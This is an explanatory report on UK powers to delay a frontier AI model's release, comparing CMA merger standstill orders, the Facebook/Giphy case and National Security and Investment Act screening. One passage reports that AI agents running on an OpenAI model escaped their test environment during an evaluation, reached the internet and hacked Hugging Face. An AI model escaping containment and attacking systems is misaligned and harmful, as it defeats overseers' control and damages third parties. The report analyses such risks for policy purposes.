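# Powers to delay a frontier AI model's release in the United Kingdom

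## What a release hold is and what UK law allows today

A release hold is any legal bar on releasing an AI model while a public body reviews it. No UK statute provides one for the most capable models. If government testers found something worrying in a model a week before its planned launch, a minister could ask the developer to delay. The developer might well agree, but no law would make it wait if it refused.

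Two parliamentary committees asked for a change in the autumn of 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, called for an AI Bill and a single AI regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the UK's framework. Neither committee's proposals are law. But Parliament has already given public bodies the power to stop a merger, an acquisition, a medicine, a financial firm or a suspect product while they investigate, and those powers are probably the best available evidence of how a hold on an AI model would work.

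### Models, weights and testing before launch

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same model can draft a letter, write software and look for security flaws in someone else's software, so a regulator has no single intended use to judge it against.

Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers. Customers use the model over the internet, and the developer can watch for misuse, tighten its filters, block an account or withdraw the model.

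The alternative is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and modify. Some of these models need specialised hardware, while others are small enough to run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Once copies have spread, the developer cannot get them back. A regulator can still order a closed model offline a day after its release, but by then it is too late to stop the release of an open-weight model.

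Open-weight models also limit what a hold on a closed model could achieve. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. If that gap persists and a closed model is held back because of its hacking ability, a comparable model will be free to download within months. The delay may still be worthwhile, particularly if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the model can find. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models of both kinds. Anyone drafting a hold would therefore have to settle which acts,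 by which companies, UK law can forbid.

The evidence for a hold would come from pre-deployment testing, in which the developer gives outside testers access to a finished or nearly finished model before its public release. The testers set it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and try to get past the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The results are seldom a clear pass or fail. For example, testers might find that the model completes an attack in some fraction of attempts, and that they can get past its safeguards after a few days of trying. The developer currently decides whether such results are serious enough to delay a launch.

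### Standstill powers and pre-clearance

A law could create a hold in either of two ways, and driving supplies an everyday example of each.

A standstill power is a discretionary power to order a pause in a release that would otherwise be lawful. A police officer uses a similar power when signalling a car to pull over. The driver was entitled to be on the road and did not need the officer's permission to set out, but must still stop. Pre-clearance is a rule that makes a release unlawful until a public body has approved it. The driving test works this way, because a learner may not drive alone until an examiner has passed them, however well they drive.

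If officials do nothing, the launch goes ahead under a standstill power but waits under pre-clearance. To use a standstill power, officials therefore have to know about the model, find grounds for an order and issue it in time. Under pre-clearance, the developer loses out if the authority is slow or overcautious, even if the model is harmless. The minister with a week to go would have to decide quickly on incomplete test results under a standstill power. Under pre-clearance, the developer could not have fixed a launch date without approval.

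### What AISI can do

The government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, calls it the world's first state-sponsored organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, and describes its primary role as testing new models before and after release. *Artificial Intelligence* (Kanishka Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the testing as voluntary collaboration with leading developers and puts the total at over 30 models in roughly two years.

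The institute's access to models was inconsistent at first. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before launch (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee regarded refusals as a breach of what companies had agreed at the November 2023 AI summit. Publicity was almost the only sanction available, and the committee proposed that the next government identify the developers responsible.

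AISI's access seems to have improved since then. The Cabinet Office said in a statement that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, September 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how complete the access is, though. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given AISI the kind of early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3, Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models under test (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

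The AI Security Institute (AISI) is constrained mainly by its lack of legal power, not by money. The Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts the yearly budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which would make AISI's about $80 million. Without a statute, a UK government can do most of what a private person can, such as hire scientists, sign agreements and test a model that its owner has handed over. But it needs legislation to order a company to do something or refrain from doing it, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights describes AISI as having no statutory power. The committee adds that regulators also cannot test AI systems before release, or prevent the release of a system they consider an unacceptable risk. UK laws that could apply to AI do so mainly once somebody uses a system, which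 leaves the responsibility on users and not on designers.

Parliament has come closest to creating a power to delay releases in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety. According to Rough, the power relates particularly to harms from illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it by mid-October 2026. It would be poorly suited to a model that is dangerous because, for example, it is skilled at attacking computer networks.

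AISI can tell the developer and ministers what it has found. It wrote to ministers in November 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham read part of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the MPs who chair the Commons' other committees. In the passages quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI believes, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could on the current course advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham's response stayed within the voluntary system. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

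There is a reasonable case that this is enough. AISI sees important models early, and developers do sometimes slow down voluntarily. On the day Burnham gave his evidence, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, WSOC-TV reported. Companies may also share less with a government tester if they expect it to block their releases. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that a developer that cooperates only by choice can still keep a new model from testers until launch, stay quiet about an incident, or do nothing when a public assessment of the model's safety differs from its own. The last of these is the minister's problem, because a hold would be needed only when the company and the government disagree about the risk, which is when voluntary restraint can't be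 relied on.

### The November 2026 proposal

The same committee opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its report, HC 689, appeared on 18 November. The report is the first of a planned series, and the committee agreed it within a month of the first session, so it is better read as a specification for a bill than as a draft of one.

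Developers told the MPs on the committee that they would not release unsafe models. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the committee is concerned that companies apply different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own systems meet them. The committee therefore wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The government has promised binding rules since 2024 but has not introduced any.

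Under the committee's scheme, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence for those decisions, and a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the resulting requirements. A separate regulator would let AISI keep working with developers as a scientific partner while another body issued the orders, however much that advantage mattered to the committee. The drawback is that developers would know the regulator was basing its orders on AISI's findings.

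In rough outline, SCL's account is that the developer of a "designated high-risk system" would have to produce a safety assessment before deployment, substantiate its claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access to check them. The regulator could require that independent verification, and could delay or prohibit deployment. If the system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially after deployment, a new assessment would follow, and the regulator could suspend the service if the developer could not adequately control the risks.

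This looks more like a standstill power with a filing duty attached than pre-clearance. The developer would need an independently scrutinised assessment but not the regulator's approval, so it could launch once its paperwork was in order unless the regulator stepped in. The filing duty is there so that the regulator learns about the model in time to use the power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights leaned towards pre-clearance, at least for high-risk AI systems. Its proposals include the idea that these systems could need approval before release or deployment, as reported in Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

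HC 689 lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release, including the release of open weights, as a separate gap. The committee had heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied and distributed them widely. For those models, a power to suspend a service is useless, and so is reassessment after a change, because strangers will be changing their own copies. Any legal protection therefore has to apply before publication. A bill could coherently require approval for open-weight releases and provide only a standstill power over closed ones.

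The committee also wants powers that go beyond a release hold. SCL reports that the regulator would be able to pause high-risk training and testing, and a recent incident shows why. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026 agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face. A release hold would not have prevented this attack, because it began during the developer's own testing.

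### How the Human Rights Act treats a statute and a decision

A developer that lost a launch date to a hold might well go to court and argue, among other things, that the hold breached its rights under the Human Rights Act 1998. The Act makes most of the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights enforceable in UK courts. The obvious one for a developer is Article 1 of Protocol 1 (A1P1), which protects possessions and expressly covers companies as well as individuals. It is far from certain that the chance to launch a product on a given day counts as a possession. If it does, and the hold goes further than A1P1 allows, what the court can do depends heavily on whether Parliament or the regulator imposed the hold.

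Section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority, such as a regulator, to act incompatibly with a Convention right. If a regulator ordered one developer to hold back one model, and the order breached the right to property in Article 1 of Protocol 1 (A1P1), a court could quash the order and the launch could go ahead. Under section 8 the court could also award damages, but only if it considers them necessary to give the developer "just satisfaction".

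UK courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under section 3 of the Human Rights Act, they must read legislation compatibly with Convention rights so far as possible, so a court might read a loosely worded power to delay "any model" as permitting only proportionate delays. Where the wording rules out a compatible reading, the High Court or a court above it may make a declaration of incompatibility under section 4. The statute would remain valid, so the developer would still have to wait, and the government and Parliament would decide whether to change the law. Suing the regulator would not help the developer either, because section 6 provides a defence for an authority that could not have acted differently under the statute.

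A court can quash ministers' regulations if they breach a Convention right, unless the parent Act makes the breach unavoidable. This could matter a good deal for AI because ministers would probably put the technical thresholds in regulations, which they can update much faster than Parliament can pass a new Act.

A pre-clearance rule written into an Act of Parliament ("no release without approval") would be harder to challenge successfully in a UK court than a series of standstill orders, each of which is a new decision that can be challenged on its own facts. The advantage is limited, because the regulator would still decide whether to approve a release, and a developer could challenge a refusal or an unreasonable delay much as it would challenge a standstill order. A developer that loses in the UK courts can also apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which can find a statute in breach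 of the Convention as readily as an official's order. Ministers would have to consider compatibility early in either case, because section 19 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires the minister in charge of a bill to state, before its second reading, either that its provisions are compatible with Convention rights or that the government wishes to proceed even though the minister cannot say so.

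## Merger control: orders that keep two companies apart during a review

Two companies can usually merge in the UK without permission. They can tell the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, after completing the deal or not at all. If the CMA investigates, it can use a standstill power to order them to keep their businesses apart until it has finished. Facebook resisted such an order after buying Giphy in 2020.

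### Why companies can complete first

Most other countries make merging companies wait for clearance, according to the CMA's current guidance, *Interim measures in merger investigations* (2025). The UK lets companies judge for themselves whether their deal is likely to harm competition, so that clearly harmless mergers can go ahead without delay.

Because notifying the CMA of a merger is voluntary, its review may start after the deal is done. By then the buyer may have moved staff, combined computer systems and closed product lines, and may have left no independent business to sell if the merger turns out to harm competition. The Court of Appeal, in *Facebook v. CMA* (2021), gave the example of a buyer that quickly drops the parts of its own business that compete with the company it has bought. Making the buyer sell that company would not restore the lost competition. The CMA therefore describes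 its power to freeze a merger as the "necessary corollary" of a voluntary system.

The review has two stages. In Phase 1, the CMA has up to 40 working days to decide whether the merger may substantially lessen competition. If the CMA decides it may, and the companies do not offer an acceptable remedy, it refers the merger to Phase 2, an in-depth investigation of up to 24 weeks, which the CMA can extend by up to eight weeks.

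### What an initial enforcement order does

The CMA's main tool in Phase 1 is the initial enforcement order, made under section 72 of the Enterprise Act 2002. The CMA can make one when it is considering whether to refer a merger and has reasonable grounds for suspecting that two businesses have combined or are arranging to. It does not need evidence that the merger would harm competition. The Court of Appeal called this threshold "very low" and accepted that it had to be, because the CMA has to act before it has any real information.

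The order's purpose must be to prevent "pre-emptive action", meaning anything that might prejudice the investigation or hinder a remedy. The CMA has to show only that such action is possible, not that it is likely. A release hold drafted in the same way would let a regulator act as soon as it suspected that a developer was about to release a model of a certain class, before anyone had found anything wrong with it.

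The CMA also uses a standard form so that it can act quickly. When it investigates a completed merger, it normally makes an order very soon after its first letter to the companies, and it usually gives them one working day to comment on the draft. The CMA's *Template Initial Enforcement Order* (2025) begins with a general ban on pre-emptive action, followed by specific duties. The two businesses must operate separately and keep their own brands, customer lists and computer systems. The buyer must fund both according to their pre-merger plans. Neither business may change its key staff or pass confidential information to the other, and both must maintain the range and quality of what they sell in the UK. The chief executives, or people the CMA accepts in their place, sign statements that their companies have complied, normally every fortnight.

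Under the order, the companies can keep trading as usual, including by winning new customers, and the template does not require them to reverse anything they finished before the order began. The CMA has a separate power to make them undo earlier steps if it suspects they were pre-emptive. During its Phase 2 review of the merger between Tobii and Smartbox, it ordered Smartbox to restart development projects and resume supplying products that it had dropped.

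A company that wants to do something the order forbids must ask for a derogation, which is the CMA's written consent to a particular action. The CMA will typically refuse unless the company shows that the action:

- is strictly necessary to keep the acquired business viable, where that is relevant;
- cannot wait for the decision on the merger; and
- is clearly unlikely to affect any remedy.

Showing that the company could reverse the step later is not enough. The CMA often lets a buyer provide payroll, insurance or credit to the business it has bought, but it is unlikely to let the two combine their sales teams or software development. It does not approve anything retrospectively.

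The CMA has no staff inside the companies to check compliance, so it can make the buyer appoint and pay for a monitoring trustee, an independent firm that reports on it. If the acquired company's managers have left or have reason to favour the buyer, the CMA can require a hold separate manager, who runs the business day to day and reports to the CMA. A similar arrangement could be useful for AI. For example, a regulator could let a developer keep testing a model with selected customers while its release is on hold, with an independent monitor checking who has access.

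The CMA can fine a company that breaches an order up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. For orders made since 1 January 2025, it can also impose a daily fine of up to 5% of daily turnover, according to its *Interim Measures and derogations* (2025). The daily fine is probably the more relevant precedent for a release hold, because a company that has launched early gains from every further day on the market. Since 1 January 2025, the CMA has also been able to fine companies for giving it false or misleading information. Doing so knowingly or recklessly was already a crime.

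An initial enforcement order has no fixed expiry date. It ends if the CMA clears the merger or accepts a remedy in Phase 1. Otherwise, it can continue until the end of Phase 2, unless a later order or agreed undertakings replace it. The CMA can also lift it early, and typically does so once it has provisionally concluded in Phase 1 that there is no problem.

### Automatic bars and the waiting period for designated firms

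Some restrictions apply without an order. If the CMA refers a planned merger to Phase 2, section 78 of the Enterprise Act stops the companies from acquiring shares in each other without the CMA's consent. In Phase 1, by contrast, the CMA typically lets a deal complete and concentrates on preventing integration. Section 77 separately stops companies that have already merged from taking further steps to complete or extend the deal.

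The automatic bar in section 78 is simpler than an order but easier to avoid. It covers only shares, so it does not apply to a buyer purchasing a company's factories or contracts. It also exempts a buyer that was already bound to complete when the reference was made. The CMA says it is likely to consider an order blocking completion if it expects companies to rely on such gaps.

Parliament has to define in advance the act that an automatic ban forbids, whereas officials can aim an order at whatever conduct worries them. EU law illustrates the difficulty of relying on a ban. It automatically forbids companies to implement a large merger before clearance. The Danish competition authority decided that KPMG's Danish firm had broken a ban of this type by giving notice to leave KPMG's international network ahead of its merger with Ernst & Young. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, because leaving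 the network did not help to put the merger into effect, even if it affected the market. Facebook later relied on this case, but the Court of Appeal declined to read the UK power to make orders in the same narrow way. For AI, a ban on "public release" might not cover a developer that gave a model to thousands of business customers under contract, but an order could.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added a short automatic wait for the few firms that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status", which roughly means entrenched market power in an important digital activity. The CMA made the first designations, of Google and Apple, in October 2025. A designated firm must report a deal before completing it if the deal is worth at least £25 million, involves a target with a UK connection, and takes the firm's holding to 15% of the shares or votes, or past 25%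 or 50%. The CMA has five working days to decide whether the report is complete, and the firm must then wait another five.

The firm does not need approval and can complete the deal after the wait if the CMA does nothing. The purpose is to give the CMA enough warning to make an order in time, much like the filing duty that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes for AI. An equivalent AI law could apply only to a handful of named developers, so smaller companies would not have to file. But ten working days may be too short for a new model. The CMA can make an order after reading about a deal, whereas a safety regulator would probably want test results, and outside testers need time with the model to produce them. The regulator would have to either receive the model earlier or order a longer delay with little evidence.

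### Facebook and Giphy

Facebook (now Meta) completed its purchase of Giphy on 15 May 2020 for about $400 million. Giphy's library of GIFs, the short silent clips people add to messages, was built into apps including WhatsApp, TikTok and Snapchat. Facebook did not ask the CMA for approval first and, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2021) notes, had no legal duty to. The CMA made its initial enforcement order on 9 June, 25 days after completion.

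The order used the standard template, so its specific duties applied to the whole of Facebook. The company complained that these duties covered hundreds of businesses and more than 50,000 employees around the world, even though Giphy supplied only one small input to some of its services. On 10 June it asked the CMA to exempt everything unrelated to GIFs. It argued mainly that the CMA could at most force it to sell Giphy, which would remain separate and saleable even if the rest of Facebook carried on as normal.

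The CMA said it could not decide on this request until Facebook explained how Giphy connected to the rest of its business, which Facebook would not do. This is often loosely described as a refusal by the CMA. Facebook challenged the CMA's position in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The Tribunal dismissed the case in November 2020, finding that the CMA had acted rationally in seeking more information. There were real questions to answer, including whether Facebook's own sticker library might compete with Giphy.

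The Court of Appeal dismissed Facebook's appeal in May 2021. It held that the CMA's powers went well beyond ordering a sale. If Facebook had abandoned its sticker library because of the merger, for instance, the CMA could in theory have made it reverse that decision. The court therefore found good reason to restrict Facebook's business as well as Giphy's. It said the central problem was "entirely of Facebook's own making".

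The Tribunal thought Facebook appeared to have good grounds for calling the order "unnecessarily wide and burdensome", and accepted that Facebook's first compliance statement had fallen due before anyone could settle the exemptions. It still found for the CMA, because Facebook had not supplied the information the CMA needed to narrow the order. After receiving that information, the CMA granted a modified exemption on 29 June 2021, more than a year after the request.

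Facebook had acted that year as if it already had the exemption. Every fortnight it sent the CMA a compliance statement that left out the parts of its business it thought the order should not cover. In October 2021 the CMA fined it £50.5 million, of which £50 million was for these incomplete statements and £500,000 was for twice changing its chief compliance officer without consent, according to the CMA's *Decision to impose a penalty on Facebook, Inc* (2021). The CMA objected that, without full reports, it could not tell whether Facebook had harmed Giphy or integrated the two businesses. It did not need to show that Facebook had done either.

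The £50 million fine was far larger than the CMA's earlier penalties for breaching such orders, which had ranged from £100,000 to £325,000, but it was only 0.09% of Facebook's worldwide turnover. The maximum was 5%, or about £2.8 billion. A frontier developer might well accept a fine of that proportion rather than delay a valuable launch. The CMA fined Facebook again in February 2022 for further breaches of the order.

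The restrictions lasted much longer than the two review periods. Phase 1 formally began only on 28 January 2021, according to the chronology in the CMA's *Facebook, Inc (now Meta Platforms, Inc) / Giphy, Inc merger inquiry*. By then the order had been in force for more than seven months. Phase 1 took eight weeks and Phase 2 took eight months, after extensions. On 30 November 2021 the CMA told Facebook to sell Giphy.

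Facebook challenged that decision too. The CMA's *Notice of Making a Final Order* (2022) postponed the start of the sale process until the litigation was over. In July 2022 the Tribunal sent the case back to the CMA, which let Facebook comment on findings it had previously seen only in redacted form. The CMA's *Notice of Revoking the Final Order* (2022) replaced the final order with a new interim one while the CMA reconsidered the case. The CMA reached the same conclusion in October, and Shutterstock completed its purchase of Giphy on 23 June 2023.

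| Period | Order in force | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2020 to 29 March 2022 | Initial enforcement order | Nearly 22 months |
| 29 March to 18 July 2022 | First final order, with the sale postponed | Under 4 months |
| 18 July 2022 to 6 January 2023 | Interim order while the CMA reconsidered | Under 6 months |
| 6 January to 23 June 2023 | Second final order, until the sale | Under 6 months |

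Facebook was therefore under at least one order for just over three years. The burden varied because the June 2021 exemption released parts of its business and the CMA granted dozens of other consents. Some of that time was due to Facebook's conduct and litigation, but none of the orders ended because a time limit ran out.

### How well the comparison fits an AI model

The orders served their purpose, since Giphy still existed as a business that someone else could buy. But when the CMA (2021) announced that Facebook must sell Giphy, it said the merger had "already removed a potential challenger" in display advertising. Even in merger control, which depends on being able to reverse a deal, some damage can happen before the freeze or despite it.

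A release hold would probably harm a company more than an initial enforcement order does. An initial enforcement order delays the buyer's benefits from combining two businesses, but both continue to trade, and it rarely stops a product launch. The closest it comes to doing so is the duty in paragraph 5(d) of the template to maintain the range and quality of products, which mainly guards against a company withdrawing or running down what it sells. The duty can still affect product decisions, and the CMA's *Derogation Consent Letter* (2021) gave Facebook permission under paragraph 5(d) for certain actions that September. A release hold, by contrast, is meant to stop a launch. The developer could keep selling its older models, but the new one would lose more of its lead over competitors each month. Parliament accepted a very low threshold for merger orders when their usual effect was to delay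 integration, and the same threshold would not necessarily be fair for a release hold.

For a closed model, the CMA's usual approach in Phase 1 suggests a milder measure than a ban. The regulator could let the launch go ahead but keep it reversible, by requiring the developer to keep the weights on its own servers, record how customers use the model, and stay ready to withdraw it. This would work well if the worry was that safeguards might need improving. However, the CMA can usually let a merger complete because the harm to customers tends to be gradual, through higher prices or less choice. If a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers in its first week, these conditions would work badly, because withdrawing the model would not undo the attack.

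The CMA says it may block a merger's completion even in Phase 1 if completion would itself cause changes that are difficult or costly to reverse, such as the loss of a regulatory licence or of key staff. Publishing a model's weights would always meet that description, because an open-weight release has no reversible stage. The precedent therefore supports stopping an open-weight release before it happens. It gives less support to stopping a closed release when imposing conditions on it would be enough.

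The treatment of derogations is perhaps the most useful part of the regime for AI. A regulator reviewing a new model has the same problem as the CMA, but worse, because the developer knows far more about the model than anyone else. If the regulator starts with a broad order and relaxes it as evidence arrives, the developer has a reason to share what it knows. The Facebook case shows how this can fail when neither side gives way. A year's stalemate would matter more for a model than for a library of GIFs, because open-weight models are only months behind. By the time the developer got permission to release its model, free alternatives could already have matched it.

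The case is also a reason not to copy section 72 without adding a time limit. Facebook's order had been in force for more than seven months before Phase 1 began, because the statutory time limit covered only the CMA's investigation. A hold on an AI model would need a time limit that starts on the day of the order.

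## National security screening: acquisitions that are void without approval

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, some purchases need the government's approval before they complete. A purchase completed without that approval is void, meaning that in law it never took effect. This pre-clearance requirement differs from merger control, which lets a buyer complete a deal first and answer questions later. For other purchases, the Act gives ministers a standstill power, which lets them step in if they see a risk.

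### Which purchases need approval

Both parts of the Act depend on a "trigger event", in which someone gains control of an organisation or an asset. A buyer gains control of a company when, for example, its holding of shares or votes passes 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. A smaller stake counts if it gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy. Someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it or direct its use. The Act's examples of assets include algorithms, source code and software.

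A buyer must get approval to gain control, through shares or votes, of a company that carries on specified activities in the UK. The activities fall into 17 areas, including AI, advanced robotics and civil nuclear power (Stevens & Bolton, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*). Ministers define the areas in regulations, so they can change them without a new Act. They proposed updating the AI area in July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the minister responsible, Darren Jones, published the response to the consultation in March 2026 (Jones, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, 2026). The proposals would narrow the AI area, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

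Outside those areas, a buyer can complete a deal without notifying the government. The minister can call the deal in if they reasonably suspect that it has created, or may create, a risk to national security. They must do this within six months of becoming aware of the deal and within five years of the deal taking place. Companies that want certainty can notify voluntarily.

Completing an acquisition without the required approval is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. As an alternative to prosecution, the minister can fine a business up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A void acquisition can become valid if the minister approves it afterwards.

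### One AI acquisition from notice to decision

Suppose a Canadian company agrees to buy all the shares in a British AI developer whose work falls within the specified area. They can sign the contract, but the buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before completing the purchase. Officials in the Cabinet Office's Investment Security Unit (ISU) first check that the notice contains enough information. By law, they need only decide whether to accept it "as soon as reasonably practicable", and Goodwin reports that this took an average of 11 working days in the latest reporting year. The statutory review period starts when the government tells the buyer that it has accepted the notice.

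| Stage | Time limit | What the minister needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the accepted notice | 30 working days | Reasonable suspicion of a possible risk, to call the deal in |
| Initial period after call-in | 30 working days | Reasonable belief that there is a risk, and that more time is necessary |
| Additional period | 45 working days | A risk that is more likely than not, to agree an extension |
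| Agreed extension | Whatever the buyer and minister agree in writing | A risk that is more likely than not, and an order that is necessary and proportionate |

The minister can make a final order at any point after call-in if the last test is met. Without agreed extensions, the three fixed periods add up to 105 working days, or about 21 weeks. The minister needs stronger grounds at each stage to prolong the review. A release hold could usefully copy this progression, which initial enforcement orders in merger control lack. For example, a regulator might need only a suspicion to stop a launch for two weeks, but test results to stop it for three months.

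After call-in, though, the minister can stop the clock by sending the Canadian buyer or the developer an information notice demanding documents or answers. The clock restarts once the government confirms a reply or, if nobody replies, confirms that the deadline in the notice has passed. A company therefore can't keep the clock stopped by refusing to cooperate, but the minister can prolong the review by sending another notice. The government is using these notices more often, according to Paul Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published*.

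The minister must decide before the period ends, but under the Act a missed deadline does not count as approval. An acquisition subject to compulsory notification is valid only if the minister approves it. If the minister missed the deadline, the Canadian buyer could ask a court to review the failure to act.

Once the minister has called the deal in, an interim order can prevent pre-emptive action, as in merger control, but here the minister must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. In the example, the purchase already has to wait, so an interim order would cover other steps, such as the developer handing over its source code early. For a deal outside the 17 areas, the minister would need an interim order to stop completion. Before call-in, a buyer that has notified voluntarily can still complete the deal while officials read its notice.

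An interim order can also bind people and companies abroad if they carry on business in the UK, and can require them to keep its contents secret. The government does not have to publish anything about a deal before it makes a final order, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). Secrecy would be harder to maintain if a developer had already announced the launch of its AI model.

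The review ends with either a final notification, which lets the deal proceed, or a final order. The order can block the deal, attach conditions or, if the deal has already been completed, require the buyer to sell. Before making a final order, the minister must consider any arguments the companies have made.

### How often the government intervenes

The latest annual report covers April 2025 to March 2026. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports 1,135 compulsory notifications and 147 voluntary ones. Most of the other figures below come from Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* and Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026).

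| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Notifications reviewed | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Deals called in | 56 | 60 |
| Cleared after call-in | 35 | 44 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Called-in deals that the parties withdrew | 5 | 4 |

Of the 60 call-ins in 2025–26, 54 were notified deals (4.4% of the notifications reviewed), and officials found the other six through their own monitoring. Eight of the nine final orders let the deal proceed with conditions, according to the law firm Katten, and the other blocked it. A compulsory approval system therefore doesn't necessarily block many deals. The figures don't count risky buyers whom the Act deterred from making an offer, so they probably understate its effect.

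An ordinary deal that uses the whole first review period waits about eight weeks for approval, including the average time for acceptance of the filing. Complex deals take approximately 110 working days (about five months) from filing to resolution, according to Paul Weiss. In 2025–26, the government made final decisions on 53 called-in deals and cleared 44 of them (83%) without conditions.

A similar clearance rate would be harder to defend for AI models, because a developer who waits five months may lose most of its lead over open-weight models, while a buyer usually still gets the company it wanted after the same wait. But the ISU handles more than a thousand notices a year. A body that reviewed only frontier models would have far fewer cases and could give each one more attention, if it had enough qualified testers.

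### LetterOne and the forced sale of Upp

The first court challenge to an order under the Act concerned a broadband company. In January 2021 LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, paid £100 for a British company that was not yet operating. It built the company into Upp, which had a fibre network across eight towns in East Anglia by January 2022. According to Mrs Justice Farbey's judgment in *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024), an official had told LetterOne that she could not imagine ministers calling in the purchase.

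Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the UK imposed sanctions on four of LetterOne's founders. On 5 May the government called in LetterOne's purchase of Upp, using a power to review deals made as far back as November 2020. The same day, it demanded information and made an interim order to preserve the status quo at Upp. On 19 December the business secretary ordered LetterOne to sell all its shares in Upp.

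The review took seven and a half months, although the two fixed periods after call-in add up to only 75 working days, or about 15 weeks. The government had to give notice of the second period before the first ended, and it did so on 10 October, so the first period of 30 working days lasted more than five months. During that time it sent information notices to Upp and to one of LetterOne's owners, which pause the count of working days and would explain much of the difference. A statutory limit on a release hold would give a developer little protection if the regulator could pause the count as freely.

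LetterOne accepted that the minister could make some kind of order. It mainly argued that a forced sale breached A1P1, the right to property, because milder measures would have been enough. Officials had drawn up a package of such measures. Under it, Upp would have restricted the information that LetterOne could see, submitted to independent audits and kept the group's representatives away from sensitive sites. LetterOne would have kept its shares and three of the seven board seats.

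The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, advised that this package would not meaningfully reduce the risks. LetterOne also argued that company law and data protection law left the owners little opportunity to do harm. According to Travers Smith's *Stringent UK company and data protection laws are no defence*, the court considered this irrelevant because hostile actors might use deceit or pressure to exploit the owners' connection to Upp. Officials also had to plan for the possibility that the founders would regain control once the sanctions ended.

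The officials' assessment noted that the government would have no other opportunity to review the purchase. Farbey took this to reflect the Act's limit of one call-in for each trigger event. That limit gives officials a reason to be strict the first time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed reassessing AI models after a material change, which could make a regulator more willing to start with conditions, at least for closed models.

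LetterOne argued that the court should show the minister no deference, because the ISU had no expertise in how an owner might exploit a broadband network. Farbey disagreed, because Parliament had entrusted ministers with assessing national security risk, and the court was not equipped to make the policy judgements involved in choosing measures. The ISU could also rely on specialists elsewhere in government. The official's early reassurance did not bind ministers after circumstances had changed, which suggests that a developer could not rely heavily on an encouraging remark from an AISI tester.

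The court went further in one passage, describing a minister's choice of which statutory power to use as "either non-justiciable or on the cusp of being so", as quoted in Linklaters' *First ever appeal against an NSIA unwinding order*. Linklaters' conclusion that national security decisions are almost outside judicial oversight seems too strong, because the same passage distinguishes the choice of a power from whether it is exercised lawfully. The court still examined whether the sale was proportionate. It also held closed sessions to consider secret evidence, in which special advocates (security-cleared lawyers) represented LetterOne's interests.

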